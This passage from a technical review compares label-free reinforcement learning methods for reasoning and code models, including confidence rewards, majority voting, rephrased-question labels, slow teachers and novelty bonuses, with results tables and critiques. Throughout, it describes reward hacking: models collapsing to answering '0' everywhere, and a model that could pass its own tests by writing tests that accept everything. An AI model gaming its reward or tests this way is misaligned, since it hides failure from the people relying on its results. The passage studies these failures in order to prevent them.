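| Training of Qwen3-4B | One program correct | At least one of 16 correct |
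|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 34.4% |
| Reward for agreement | 27.8% | 30.9% |
| Penalty for scores below 0.5, no ceiling | 25.7% | 39.4% |
| ERPO | 36.7% | 46.3% |

The ceiling is needed because penalties push probability towards programs the model rarely writes. In a Qwen3-8B run without the ceiling, entropy kept rising and the model collapsed after about 50 steps, this time from too much randomness. Voting on outputs still permits a constant answer, since programs that ignore their input and print "0" agree perfectly. ERPO never rewards such programs directly, but it can't penalise them once every rollout is the same.

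A model can also write complete tests, with expected outputs. In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for passing its own tests lowered its average coding score from 34.7 to 31.1, or to 32.9 if it wrote new tests during training. Also training it to write better tests raised the score to between 35.1 and 39.8, depending on the rule for choosing which programs to trust. A model could trivially pass its own tests by writing ones that accept everything. To prevent this, Fan and colleagues insert small faults into a trusted program and reward tests that catch them.

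### Confidence rewards on programming problems

Confidence rewards do not require running code during training. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them: self-certainty, token-level entropy, trajectory-level entropy and probability disparity, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. All four are averages over the response.

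Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had stayed stable under majority voting in He and colleagues' mathematics experiments. They trained it on 6,753 competition problems, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, so one pass took about 105 steps. They capped responses at 8,192 tokens and used no KL penalty. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench version 5, using 279 problems from August 2024 to February 2025.

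| Reward | Peak | End of run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) |
| Token-level entropy | 16.6% (step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) |
| Trajectory-level entropy | 15.1% (step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% (step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) |

GRPO with test cases reached 15.4% at step 100, so the best confidence reward was briefly ahead. But one percentage point is fewer than three problems. The length limit may also explain much of the early rise, as it probably did on MATH500. At step 10, responses averaged about 7,300 tokens, so many must have reached the limit before the program was complete. When Jin and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens at step 80, the GRPO model scored 17.9% and the two entropy-trained models scored 14.0% and 14.7%.

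By step 100, responses under the four confidence rewards had shrunk to between 731 and 1,049 tokens, compared with about 5,300 under GRPO. The repetition ratio rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030, compared with 0.002 under GRPO. The measure of reasoning words fell from 12.5 to between 4.2 and 5.3, compared with 11.4 under GRPO. Jin and colleagues call this measure a density in one place and a count in others. If it is a count, reasoning words became more frequent relative to response length.

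The same settings also produced long responses. By steps 150 to 170, responses under every reward except self-certainty were about 8,000 tokens long, with entropy near zero. If these were the same runs, the responses first shrank and then grew until they reached the length limit. Accuracy was still 13% to 14%, so some responses contained working programs.

Confidence also became less useful for telling right programs from wrong ones. After 105 steps of self-certainty training, the model was more confident about both, and the confidence scores for the two groups overlapped more than after GRPO.

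### Larger models and newer problems

Jin and colleagues also trained two larger models, and tested on version 6 of the benchmark, which covers problems from February to May 2025.

| Model | Reward | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (16,000-token limit) | Test cases | 18.5% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Test cases | 34.6% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 41.5% | 26.3% |
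| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Test cases | 22.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Probability disparity | 17.1% | 13.3% |

Qwen3-4B is the exception. Self-certainty beat test cases by 6.9 points on version 5, and the lead lasted through step 105, but it disappeared on version 6. Version 5's older problems are more likely to have been in Qwen3's training data, so self-certainty may have helped the model recall solutions, but nobody tested this. Jin and colleagues credit the model's capacity, but that seems unlikely to be the whole reason, because the larger 7-billion-parameter model's responses collapsed much as the smallest model's did.

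The confidence rewards often did no better than random rewards. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 16,000-token limit, random rewards reached 15.2% on version 5, while the best confidence reward reached 14.5%. On AIME 2024, random rewards beat all four confidence rewards. On the 7-billion-parameter model, random and confidence rewards performed about equally well.

### Switching to test cases after 50 or 105 steps

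A short phase of confidence training could still be useful if it prepared a model for verified rewards. Jin and colleagues took checkpoints from the four runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained each for 40 more steps with GRPO and test cases.

| Reward in the first phase | GRPO from step 50 | GRPO from step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Token-level entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |
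| Trajectory-level entropy | 14.3% | 13.9%, then 12.9% |
| Probability disparity | 14.6% | 14.2% |

Fifty steps of confidence training did little harm but didn't improve the results. The scores are close to the 15.4% from GRPO alone and no better than the confidence-trained models had reached before any test cases were used. Self-certainty, for instance, had already reached 15.2% around step 50. The short phase may have reduced the number of training steps that need test cases, since GRPO alone took 100 such steps to reach 15.4% and these runs used 40. Confirming this would require a comparison with GRPO alone after 40 steps.

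A full pass did more damage under some rewards than others. Jin and colleagues write that GRPO could not recover performance from late checkpoints, which matches the results for self-certainty and trajectory-level entropy. But the model trained on token-level entropy recovered almost completely, even though its trajectory-level entropy per token had fallen from roughly 1.05 early in training to about 0.13. Verified rewards can apparently reverse this kind of collapse as long as some rollouts still pass the tests and others fail.

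### Training on the benchmark itself

In mathematics, majority voting was stable on small sets of problems. Jin and colleagues tried the confidence rewards on a small set of coding problems, the 279 in LiveCodeBench version 5, without using the test cases. Responses still collapsed, though later than in the main runs, at around step 70. Accuracy on those problems fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty as the reward, but held at about 14% with token-level entropy. Probability disparity produced the highest repetition ratio, 0.18.

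The paper describes the training as three passes through the data, but reports results up to step 136. At 64 problems per step, that would be about 31 passes, so it is unclear how often the model saw each problem.

The reward probably explains why a small dataset gave less protection here. Unlike majority votes, confidence scores almost always differ slightly between rollouts, and GRPO's rescaling turns these tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Training therefore keeps rewarding the model for shorter or more predictable text.

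### Which settings delayed collapse

Jin and colleagues varied one setting at a time on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy at the end of each run.

| Setting | Self-certainty | Token-level entropy | Trajectory-level entropy | Probability disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 9.3% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.3% |
| 8 rollouts instead of 16 | 14.6% | 13.1% | 14.1% | 13.4% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 12.8% | 12.8% | 12.9% | 13.4% |
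| Temperature 1.2 | 11.0% | 11.7% | 12.1% | 11.8% |
| KL coefficient 0.005 | 13.0% | 12.7% | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| Each batch used three times | 9.2% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 14.2% |

The runs lasted between about 70 and 200 steps, so some of the numbers may be higher only because those runs ended earlier. For self-certainty, response length is a fairer comparison. Responses still had about 3,000 tokens at step 80 with 8 rollouts, but under 1,000 by step 90 with 16. Using fewer rollouts had also delayed collapse in mathematics. The KL penalty slowed the loss of entropy in most runs but didn't prevent collapse in any of them, and the same coefficient had a similar effect in He and colleagues' experiments.

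Jin and colleagues recommend a high temperature, but in their own code generation experiments, runs at 1.2 ended below runs at 0.8 under every reward. In mathematics, by contrast, a temperature of 1.2 had delayed collapse considerably for both entropy rewards.

With self-certainty as the reward, using each batch three times reduced accuracy to 9.2% by step 103, about half as many steps as the default run took to reach 9.3%. With test cases as the reward, the same change, combined with looser clipping, raised accuracy to 17.7%. Extra updates evidently move the model further towards whatever the reward favours and are not harmful in themselves.

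The collapses resemble those in mathematics, with a slow decline, very short responses and repetition. Whether they come sooner in code is less clear. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained on mathematics problems for a whole pass of about 270 steps without collapsing, but that run used a majority-vote reward and half as many rollouts. Two entropy rewards had also made Qwen2.5-3B collapse within 40 steps of mathematics training. Separating the effect of code from that of the reward would require training the same model on both kinds of problem with identical settings.

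## Taking labels from rephrased questions or a slower copy of the model

In all the majority-vote and confidence runs so far, one model wrote the responses and determined which ones earned a reward. Such a model can earn rewards too easily by changing what it votes for. Labels fixed before training prevent this, but they keep rewarding the starting model's mistakes. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for labels that can improve during training but don't come from the responses being scored. One version takes the labels from responses to a reworded copy of each question, and the other takes them from the responses of a slowly changing copy of the model.

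### Exchanging labels with a rephrased question

Before training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites every problem with new wording and a new setting but the same answer. A problem about Sam, who earns $60 for each day he works and loses $30 for each day he doesn't, becomes one about a contractor who pays fines for delays. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The model writes eight responses to the original question and eight to the rephrased one.
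2. The program finds the most common final answer in each group.
3. It rewards responses to the original question for matching the majority answer to the rephrased one, and vice versa.
4. It computes GRPO advantages within each group and updates the model on both.

When both groups have the same majority answer, the rewards are the same as in ordinary majority voting. Suppose instead that five responses to the original question end in "7" and three in "9", while six responses to the rephrased question end in "9" and two in "7". Ordinary voting would make the model more certain of 7 on the original wording and of 9 on the rephrased one. When the groups exchange labels, the three "9" responses to the original question each get an advantage of +1.29, and the two "7" responses to the rephrased question each get +1.73. Training then shifts probability away from each group's majority answer, so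 the model becomes less certain of answers that depend on the wording.

Exchanging labels also weakens the reinforcement of answers that win the vote by chance. Suppose the model answers "0" 10% of the time on both wordings, and "0" happens to win the vote on the rephrased question with three responses. An ordinary vote would reinforce all three. With exchanged labels, "0" becomes the label for the original question. On average, only 0.8 of the eight responses to that question end in "0". In 43% of cases none do, so every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

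These votes depend heavily on which responses happen to be sampled together. In *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept one response fixed and grouped it with 100 different sets of 15 others. Under four label-free methods, the same correct response was rewarded in some groups and penalised in others.

One of those four, *Self-Harmony* (2025), combines the two wordings instead of exchanging labels. It chooses the answer whose two shares have the highest harmonic mean. Shares of 80% and 10% have the same ordinary average as shares of 50% and 40%, but their harmonic mean is 18%, compared with 44%. *Timbre* (2026) points out that the theoretical justification for this rule assumes the correct answer is equally probable under both wordings.

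### Taking labels from a slow teacher

The other version of Co-rewarding needs no rephrasing. It keeps a second copy of the model, the teacher, which writes its own eight responses to each question. The teacher's majority answer becomes the label for the trained model's responses. At each step the program also moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the trained model's:

θ_teacher ← α θ_teacher + (1 − α) θ_model

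The coefficient α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. If the trained model were held fixed, the teacher would move halfway to it in 69 steps at the initial value and in about 6,900 at the final one. The teacher therefore picks up early improvements and then almost stops changing.

The teacher is also the reference model for the KL penalty, which has a coefficient of 0.001. Because the teacher changes during training, the penalty does not tie the model to its starting point.

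A third version combines the two ideas. The teacher answers both wordings, and its majority answer to each becomes the label for the other.

### Accuracy on MATH and DAPO-14k

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on the 7,500 MATH problems or on DAPO-14k, a set of 14,109 English problems from DAPO. Each step used 128 problems, with responses of up to 3,072 tokens. The table gives MATH500 scores for three of the models.

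| Labels or reward | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO-14k | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 71.2 | 39.2 | 72.4 | 71.2 | 39.2 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 78.6 | 47.0 | 86.6 | 83.6 | 49.4 |
| Self-certainty | 80.2 | 71.6 | 43.4 | 82.0 | 68.4 | 42.4 |
| Token-level entropy | 80.2 | 77.0 | 43.4 | 79.4 | 76.6 | 44.0 |
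| Majority voting | 79.8 | 77.4 | 46.8 | 78.6 | 73.4 | 42.8 |
| Rephrased question | 81.2 | 78.8 | 50.2 | 78.4 | 73.8 | 46.0 |
| Slow teacher | 80.8 | 78.0 | 49.8 | 80.6 | 77.8 | 49.8 |
| Both | 81.4 | 78.6 | 51.6 | 81.6 | 79.2 | 48.6 |

On DAPO-14k, the slow teacher beat majority voting by 2.0 to 7.0 points, while exchanging labels made almost no difference for the two Qwen models. Self-certainty, one of the baselines, scored highest of the label-free methods on Qwen3-8B-Base. But the baseline scores for Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k come from checkpoints before collapse, and the other baseline scores probably do too, so the table doesn't show the main difference between the methods, which is whether they collapse.

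The paper highlights that Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.0 on GSM8K when trained on the slow teacher's labels, compared with 87.2 when trained on correct answers. Before this training, the model scored 27.8 on GSM8K's grade-school problems but 72.4 on MATH500, which is much harder. Formatting probably explains much of the low starting score and may also explain part of the gap between the two trained models.

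### How the baselines collapsed

Zhang and colleagues tracked accuracy on 5,000 held-out MATH problems. Accuracy collapsed quickly in every plotted run that trained on self-certainty or token-level entropy, and it also collapsed in several of the majority-voting runs. It stayed stable on both training sets when the slow teacher supplied the labels.

On DAPO-14k, the entropy and majority-vote rewards rose quickly to their highest levels. Responses became short under majority voting, while the model trained on the entropy reward repeated a few tokens until it reached the length limit. Rewards based on correct answers or a slow teacher rose gradually. Responses became longer when the reward used correct answers and stayed at a moderate length when it used the slow teacher.

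One problem gives a continued fraction equal to 109/33 and asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator. The model trained with majority voting correctly calculated 109 + 33 = 142, then boxed "0" as its answer. Rahman and colleagues had found the same failure on science problems. The entropy-trained model kept adding levels to the fraction, and the self-certainty model wrote at length about the need to understand mathematics.

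These collapses had different effects on other tasks. After training on DAPO-14k, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 2.8% on MATH500 under all three baseline rewards. On CRUX, a test of predicting what programs output, its score fell from 50.1 to 8.1 after self-certainty training and from 50.8 to 31.8 after entropy training. After majority-voting training, it barely changed, from 53.0 to 52.8, which suggests this model could still reason.

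Exchanging labels kept training stable on MATH but not on DAPO-14k. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the rewrites of MATH problems were more varied. According to a large model's comparison of each problem with its rewrite, sentence complexity changed by 9.1% on MATH and 4.2% on DAPO-14k. But DAPO-14k has harder problems and almost twice as many, and its runs were longer. In earlier work by He and colleagues, adding more problems could be enough to make majority voting collapse, so the rewrites may not be why training was unstable on DAPO-14k.

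### What the exchange and the moving teacher add

The rephrasing version trains on twice as many questions as ordinary majority voting, which could explain its higher scores. To test this, Zhang and colleagues also ran majority voting on the original MATH problems, the rephrased ones and both together, without exchanging labels.

| Training questions | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K |
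|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.8 | 89.8 | 46.8 | 78.8 |
| Rephrased | 79.2 | 91.5 | 44.0 | 78.9 |
| Both | 80.2 | 93.5 | 48.0 | 80.5 |
| Both, with exchanged labels | 81.2 | 93.7 | 50.2 | 79.5 |

The exchange itself raised the two models' scores on MATH500 by 1.0 and 2.2 points, or five and eleven problems. On GSM8K it raised one model's score by 0.2 points and lowered the other's by 1.1. This is weak evidence that exchanging labels improves accuracy. In a rerun on MATH in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the rephrasing version beat majority voting on only one of three models. Exchanging labels more clearly improves stability, because the majority answers stayed accurate throughout training on MATH, whereas under ordinary voting their accuracy fell sharply after an early peak.

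The method also depends on a capable rewriter. Qwen3-1.7B produced usable rewrites for only 2,060 of the 7,500 problems, and Qwen3-8B-Base trained with them scored 78.2 on MATH500. With rewrites from Qwen3-8B, it scored 79.2. Both scores are slightly below the 79.8 from majority voting on the original problems, so part of the method's advantage seems to come from using a rewriter four times the size of the model being trained.

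The control for the teacher version used a teacher that never changed, which lowered MATH500 scores by 1.6 to 4.8 points in four comparisons. For Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, the frozen teacher's labels stayed about 25% accurate, while the moving teacher's labels kept improving. Wilson and colleagues had similarly found that fixed labels give a weaker update than current votes.

### Whether a constant answer still earns full reward

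If a model answers "0" to every question, including the rephrased ones, both votes produce the label "0" and every response gets full reward. Exchanging labels does not rule this out, because it requires a question and its rephrased version to have the same answer but does not check whether unrelated questions do too. The collapse on DAPO-14k is further evidence that this requirement is too weak.

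With a slowly updated teacher, a model that always answers "0" gets little reward at first, because the teacher still solves problems and its label is only sometimes 0. But if the teacher eventually learns to answer "0" as well, the two always agree, and the model gets the same reward as if both answered every problem correctly. Only a teacher that never changes would remove this constant solution, so Zhang and colleagues describe their designs as making collapse more difficult.

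The runs were too short to test whether the teacher eventually follows a collapsing model. They lasted 170 to 220 steps on MATH and 300 to 330 on DAPO-14k, or roughly three passes through each set. If the program updates the teacher once per step, the starting model contributes about 22% of the teacher's weights after 300 steps, and the trained model's weights from the last 100 steps contribute about 9%. If the model had started answering "0" to everything at step 200, the teacher would have moved only slightly towards it by the end.

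The slow teacher clearly outlasted the baselines under the same conditions. A harder test would run for several thousand steps, or keep α at 0.99 so that the teacher follows the model more closely. It could also count the different final answers in each batch. When majority-vote training collapsed in Ye and colleagues' runs, this count fell rapidly as accuracy dropped, until the model gave the same answer across whole batches.

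### Rewarding a consistent path to the answer

Co-rewarding judges a response only by its final answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, also score the reasoning before it. Their method, CoVo, samples 16 responses to a question and treats each different final answer as a candidate. It divides every response into steps, for example at line breaks, and measures how likely the model would be to give each candidate at that point:

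d(sᵢ, y) = −(1/|y|) Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | sᵢ, y₁…yⱼ₋₁)

Here sᵢ is the question plus the first i steps, and |y| is the number of tokens in candidate y. A smaller distance means that the model finds the candidate more likely. Two scores follow from these distances:

- Consistency is the share of points at which the response's own final answer is the closest candidate.
- Volatility is how far through the response another candidate was last the closest.

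If the program checks a response at ten points, numbered 0 to 9, and another candidate is closest at points 0 and 3, the consistency is 0.8 and the volatility is 0.3. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average consistency was 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. The path seems to help distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones, although a model that settles on a wrong answer before it starts reasoning would also score highly.

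CoVo gives the same path reward to all responses with the same final answer. It represents each response as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. The reward is the length of the average arrow. This mainly penalises differences in volatility, although Zhang and colleagues intend it to favour low volatility. For example, two responses that each have a consistency of 0.8 get a reward of 0.8 if their volatilities are both 0.1 or both 0.9, but 0.74 if one is 0.1 and the other is 0.9.

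A curiosity term is then added to this reward:

r_cur = average surprisal of the tokens in a step − ln(KL(P ‖ U) + 1)

The term rewards reasoning that the model finds unlikely, which opposes the loss of entropy. P is the distribution of token probabilities in the step, and U is the uniform distribution. The subtracted part keeps a few extremely unlikely tokens from dominating. The term made little difference to accuracy on MATH500, where Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2 with it and 68.0 without it, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2 with it and 51.6 without it.

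On MATH500, CoVo finished within 0.4 points of majority voting on all three models tested, and its rewards stayed accurate more consistently. Training lasted only one pass through the problems, so these results give little evidence about long-term stability.

CoVo should resist one route to collapse better than a vote does. If a model works out 142 but boxes "0", its reasoning is probably closer to 142, so "0" gets a low consistency score. This works only while at least one other response ends in 142. Once all 16 responses end in "0", "0" is the only candidate answer, so it is the closest at every point. Consistency is then 1, volatility is 0 and the path reward is at its maximum. The curiosity term can still distinguish the responses, but it scores the reasoning steps, not the final answer, so it would favour more unusual text before the same "0".

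Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under majority voting, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, and that reward hacking follows if this answer is wrong. The proof gives each prompt separate logits and assumes that the most likely answer always wins the vote. Each update then raises that answer's log-probability, which cannot exceed zero.

Like the theorem by He and colleagues, this argument shows that the probability keeps rising, but not that it approaches 1. With exact gradients and a fixed learning rate, one can close this gap by noting that the increase at each step stays above a positive minimum unless the probability approaches 1. Neither the theorem nor the proposition explains why the answer would be "0" for every question.

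## Rewarding different solutions and keeping entropy up

When a majority vote picks the wrong answer, training can recover only if the model still sometimes gives the right one. Repeated training on majority votes makes that less likely because it lowers the probability of every losing answer. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces EVOL-RL, which gives a larger reward to responses that reach the majority answer through unusual reasoning. EVOL-RL also adds an entropy bonus and loosens the upper clipping limit. It keeps the model's reasoning more varied than majority voting alone does, but it doesn't prevent the model from giving the same final answer to every question.

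### Majority status first, novelty second

The program first takes a majority vote among the valid responses, those with a number in the answer box. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts get similar vectors, then measures how alike the reasoning is in each pair of responses. The novelty of response i is

uᵢ = 1 − (α s̄ᵢ + (1 − α) mᵢ)

where s̄ᵢ is its average similarity to the other responses on its side of the vote, mᵢ is its highest similarity to any other response, and α is 0.5. Within each side, the program rescales novelty so that the least novel response gets 0 and the most novel gets 1. With ũᵢ for the rescaled value, the reward is

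- 0.5 + 0.5 ũᵢ for a majority response
- −1 + 0.5 ũᵢ for a minority response
- −1 for an invalid response

The method assigns each response to a reward band by vote, then places it within that band by novelty. Even the most original minority response therefore gets a lower reward than the most repetitive majority response.

Suppose responses A, B and C end in "7", and D and E end in "9". A and B are near-copies, with a similarity of 0.9. The other similarities are 0.6 for A and C, 0.5 for B and C, 0.7 for C and D, 0.4 for D and E, and 0.3 for the remaining pairs.

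| Response | Answer | s̄ | m | Novelty | Reward | Advantage | Advantage under a plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.175 | 0.50 | +0.52 | +0.82 |
| B | 7 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.200 | 0.56 | +0.61 | +0.82 |
| C | 7 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.375 | 1.00 | +1.20 | +0.82 |
| D | 9 | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.450 | −1.00 | −1.50 | −1.22 |
| E | 9 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.600 | −0.50 | −0.83 | −1.22 |

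C gains more than twice as much as A for the same answer. If 9 is correct, the new reward penalises E less than a plain vote would, but it penalises D more. A response that disagrees with all the others gets the lowest reward, −1, because it is the least novel member of a group of one. A response with no answer also gets −1.

### The entropy bonus and asymmetric clipping

The entropy bonus adds 0.003 times the average token-level entropy to the objective. Asymmetric clipping raises GRPO's upper limit from the usual 1.2 times a token's old probability to 1.28 times and leaves the lower limit unchanged. This matters mostly for rare tokens. A token that starts at 1% probability and rises by the maximum ratio in each of ten rounds reaches 6.2% under the old limit and 11.8% under the new one.

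Agreement and entropy can be rewarded together because the vote directly lowers only the entropy of the answer, while novelty and the bonus mostly raise the entropy of the text that leads to it. For example, eight equally likely derivations that all end in "7" have an answer-level entropy of zero and a trajectory-level entropy of at least ln 8, or 2.08 nats. The bonus also applies to the tokens of the final answer, but these are a handful among hundreds.

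### Comparison with TTRL

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with either EVOL-RL or TTRL's plain majority vote, on three sets of problems without answers. Each cell in the table shows pass@1 and then pass@16 on AIME 2025, which was not in any of the training sets.

| Model | Training problems | Untrained | TTRL | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | MATH | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 17.5 / 39.9 |
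| 4B | MATH500 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 16.1 / 41.9 |
| 4B | AIME 2024 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 17.1 / 42.0 |
| 8B | MATH | 8.2 / 30.8 | 15.6 / 35.9 | 21.6 / 43.1 |
| 8B | MATH500 | 8.2 / 30.8 | 16.5 / 34.3 | 20.2 / 44.4 |
| 8B | AIME 2024 | 8.2 / 30.8 | 11.4 / 25.4 | 16.5 / 34.7 |

Across the study's five tests, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points in pass@1 and 11.8 in pass@16. The largest gaps came from training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On those problems, the 4B model trained with TTRL scored 16.7 on both measures. It solved the same five problems every time and never solved the others, so further voting could not correct any answers. The 4B model trained with EVOL-RL scored 20.6 in pass@1 and 40.9 in pass@16.

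The pass@16 scores on GPQA, one of the five tests, deserve less weight. Its questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. A model can raise its score just by varying its guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, which makes lucky guesses much rarer.

Longer reasoning could explain much of EVOL-RL's gain in accuracy over TTRL, whether or not its solutions differ from one another. Entropy and response length first fell together under both methods. They stayed low under TTRL but recovered under EVOL-RL, at what Zhou and colleagues call the "evolving point". At step 105 of training on MATH500, the 4B model's responses averaged 1,983 tokens with EVOL-RL and 488 with TTRL.

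More direct evidence comes from problems on which the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105, the share of these problems with at least one correct response fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. By step 180, it was 34.4% under TTRL and 50.9% under EVOL-RL. At step 0, when both runs should have had the same model, the shares were 46.6% and 50.1%, so differences of three or four points may be noise. Over the whole run, EVOL-RL seems to have preserved correct minority answers without making them more common.

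### Other label-free methods

Zhou and colleagues also trained the 4B model on MATH500 with three other methods. EMPO uses the softer vote, Co-Reward exchanges labels with rephrased questions, and ECHO combines entropy with confidence.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.5 / 30.0 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 67.4 / 89.6 |
| TTRL | 7.2 / 29.9 | 10.0 / 28.0 | 79.3 / 83.2 |
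| EMPO | 9.5 / 26.3 | 11.8 / 31.6 | 79.9 / 88.9 |
| Co-Reward | 10.5 / 30.3 | 13.6 / 25.9 | 77.6 / 89.2 |
| ECHO | 10.5 / 31.7 | 10.6 / 30.6 | 78.5 / 86.4 |
| EVOL-RL | 16.1 / 41.9 | 19.0 / 43.2 | 79.8 / 93.8 |

EVOL-RL has a clear advantage everywhere except in pass@1 on MATH500, where it has none. In a similar comparison after training on MATH, EVOL-RL reached 17.5 / 39.9 on AIME 2025, while EM-RL-token reached 10.5 / 30.8.

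The methods shared most of their settings, which makes the comparison cleaner but may have put some at a disadvantage. Each update used rollouts from a single problem, and He and colleagues had found that majority voting collapsed soonest with one-problem mini-batches.

The evidence on larger models is limited. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, trained on AIME 2024 for 30 steps, scored 48.2 / 71.4 on AIME 2025 with EVOL-RL and 45.3 / 67.9 with TTRL.

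### Which parts matter

Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, removing parts of the method, with the 4B model trained on AIME 2024. These results are harder to interpret than the main ones.

| Version | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.4 / 89.6 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| Full EVOL-RL | 79.6 / 93.6 | 20.6 / 40.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 |
| No novelty | 79.4 / 93.0 | 17.7 / 35.6 | 15.9 / 37.4 |
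| No asymmetric clipping | 74.1 / 89.4 | 14.1 / 26.7 | 8.1 / 31.1 |
| No entropy bonus | 66.7 / 89.8 | 10.0 / 31.4 | 6.6 / 27.8 |
| Neither bonus nor asymmetric clipping | 75.3 / 89.0 | 16.6 / 26.9 | 9.2 / 32.2 |

Novelty contributed little here. Without it, the model still scored 15.9 on AIME 2025, so a majority vote with the bonus and looser clipping accounts for about nine-tenths of the 12.5-point lead over TTRL. With training on MATH500, however, removing novelty cut pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2 to 27.0, the largest drop of any ablation.

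Removing only the entropy bonus gave lower pass@1 on all five tests than removing both the bonus and asymmetric clipping, but lower pass@16 only on AIME 2025. All ten scores are within 2.2 points of the untrained model's, which suggests that this run either learned almost nothing or broke down and left an early checkpoint as its best. That is a simpler explanation than looser clipping being harmful without a bonus. After training on MATH500, removing the bonus lowered pass@1 by at most two points. There was apparently only one run per setting, so the odd result may be due to chance.

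Adding the bonus without loosening the clipping lowered pass@1 on every test, for both training sets. Loosening the clipping without the bonus raised pass@1 on all five tests after training on MATH500. Adding only the bonus to another method therefore looks riskier than adding only the looser clipping.

Weighting novelty too heavily makes the model less accurate. Zhou and colleagues replaced the 0.5 that multiplies ũᵢ with larger values. At 1.5, the reward bands for majority and minority responses touch, and pass@1 on MATH500 fell to 59.6. At 2.0, a novel minority response can get a higher reward than a less novel majority one, and pass@1 fell to 36.4, far below the untrained model's score.

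### Varied reasoning, same answer

Zhou and colleagues support the design with a theorem about a simpler objective:

maximise E[r(y)] + λ E[d(y, y′)]

Here r is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and d measures how different two independently sampled responses are. If λ is positive but below 1/(2D), where D is the largest possible difference, every optimum gives only correct responses and uses every distinct correct approach. An optimum can't include wrong responses because moving a little probability from a wrong response to a correct one raises the expected reward by 1 per unit of probability moved and lowers the variety term by at most 2λD per unit, which is less than 1.

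The theorem assumes that the program can identify correct responses. If r instead rewards a fixed majority answer, the same argument applies with "majority" in place of "correct", and the optimum uses every distinct way of reaching that answer, right or wrong. For example, if the majority answer is "0", the optimal model writes many different solutions that all end in "0".

EVOL-RL's actual reward has the same gap. Once every rollout ends in "0", all of them are in the majority, and their rewards range from 0.5 to 1 according to novelty. GRPO turns these differences into full-sized advantages, so the model keeps learning to write more unusual text before the same "0". Under a plain majority vote, the advantages would be zero and training would stop.

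The experiments don't test whether this happens. Zhou and colleagues report that TTRL lost variety, but not that it ended up giving the same answer to every question, so EVOL-RL had no such collapse to prevent. The MATH500 run lasted 180 steps of eight problems each, or about three passes through the set.

### Entropy and accuracy under verified rewards

Other researchers control entropy directly, but they have tested their methods only with verified rewards. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates used up 73% of the entropy lost and produced 76% of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy R and token-level entropy H closely followed

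R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the data. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, accuracy rises from 37% to 48% as entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.1 nats. It can then gain only two more points, because at zero entropy R is b − a, or 50%. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one point.

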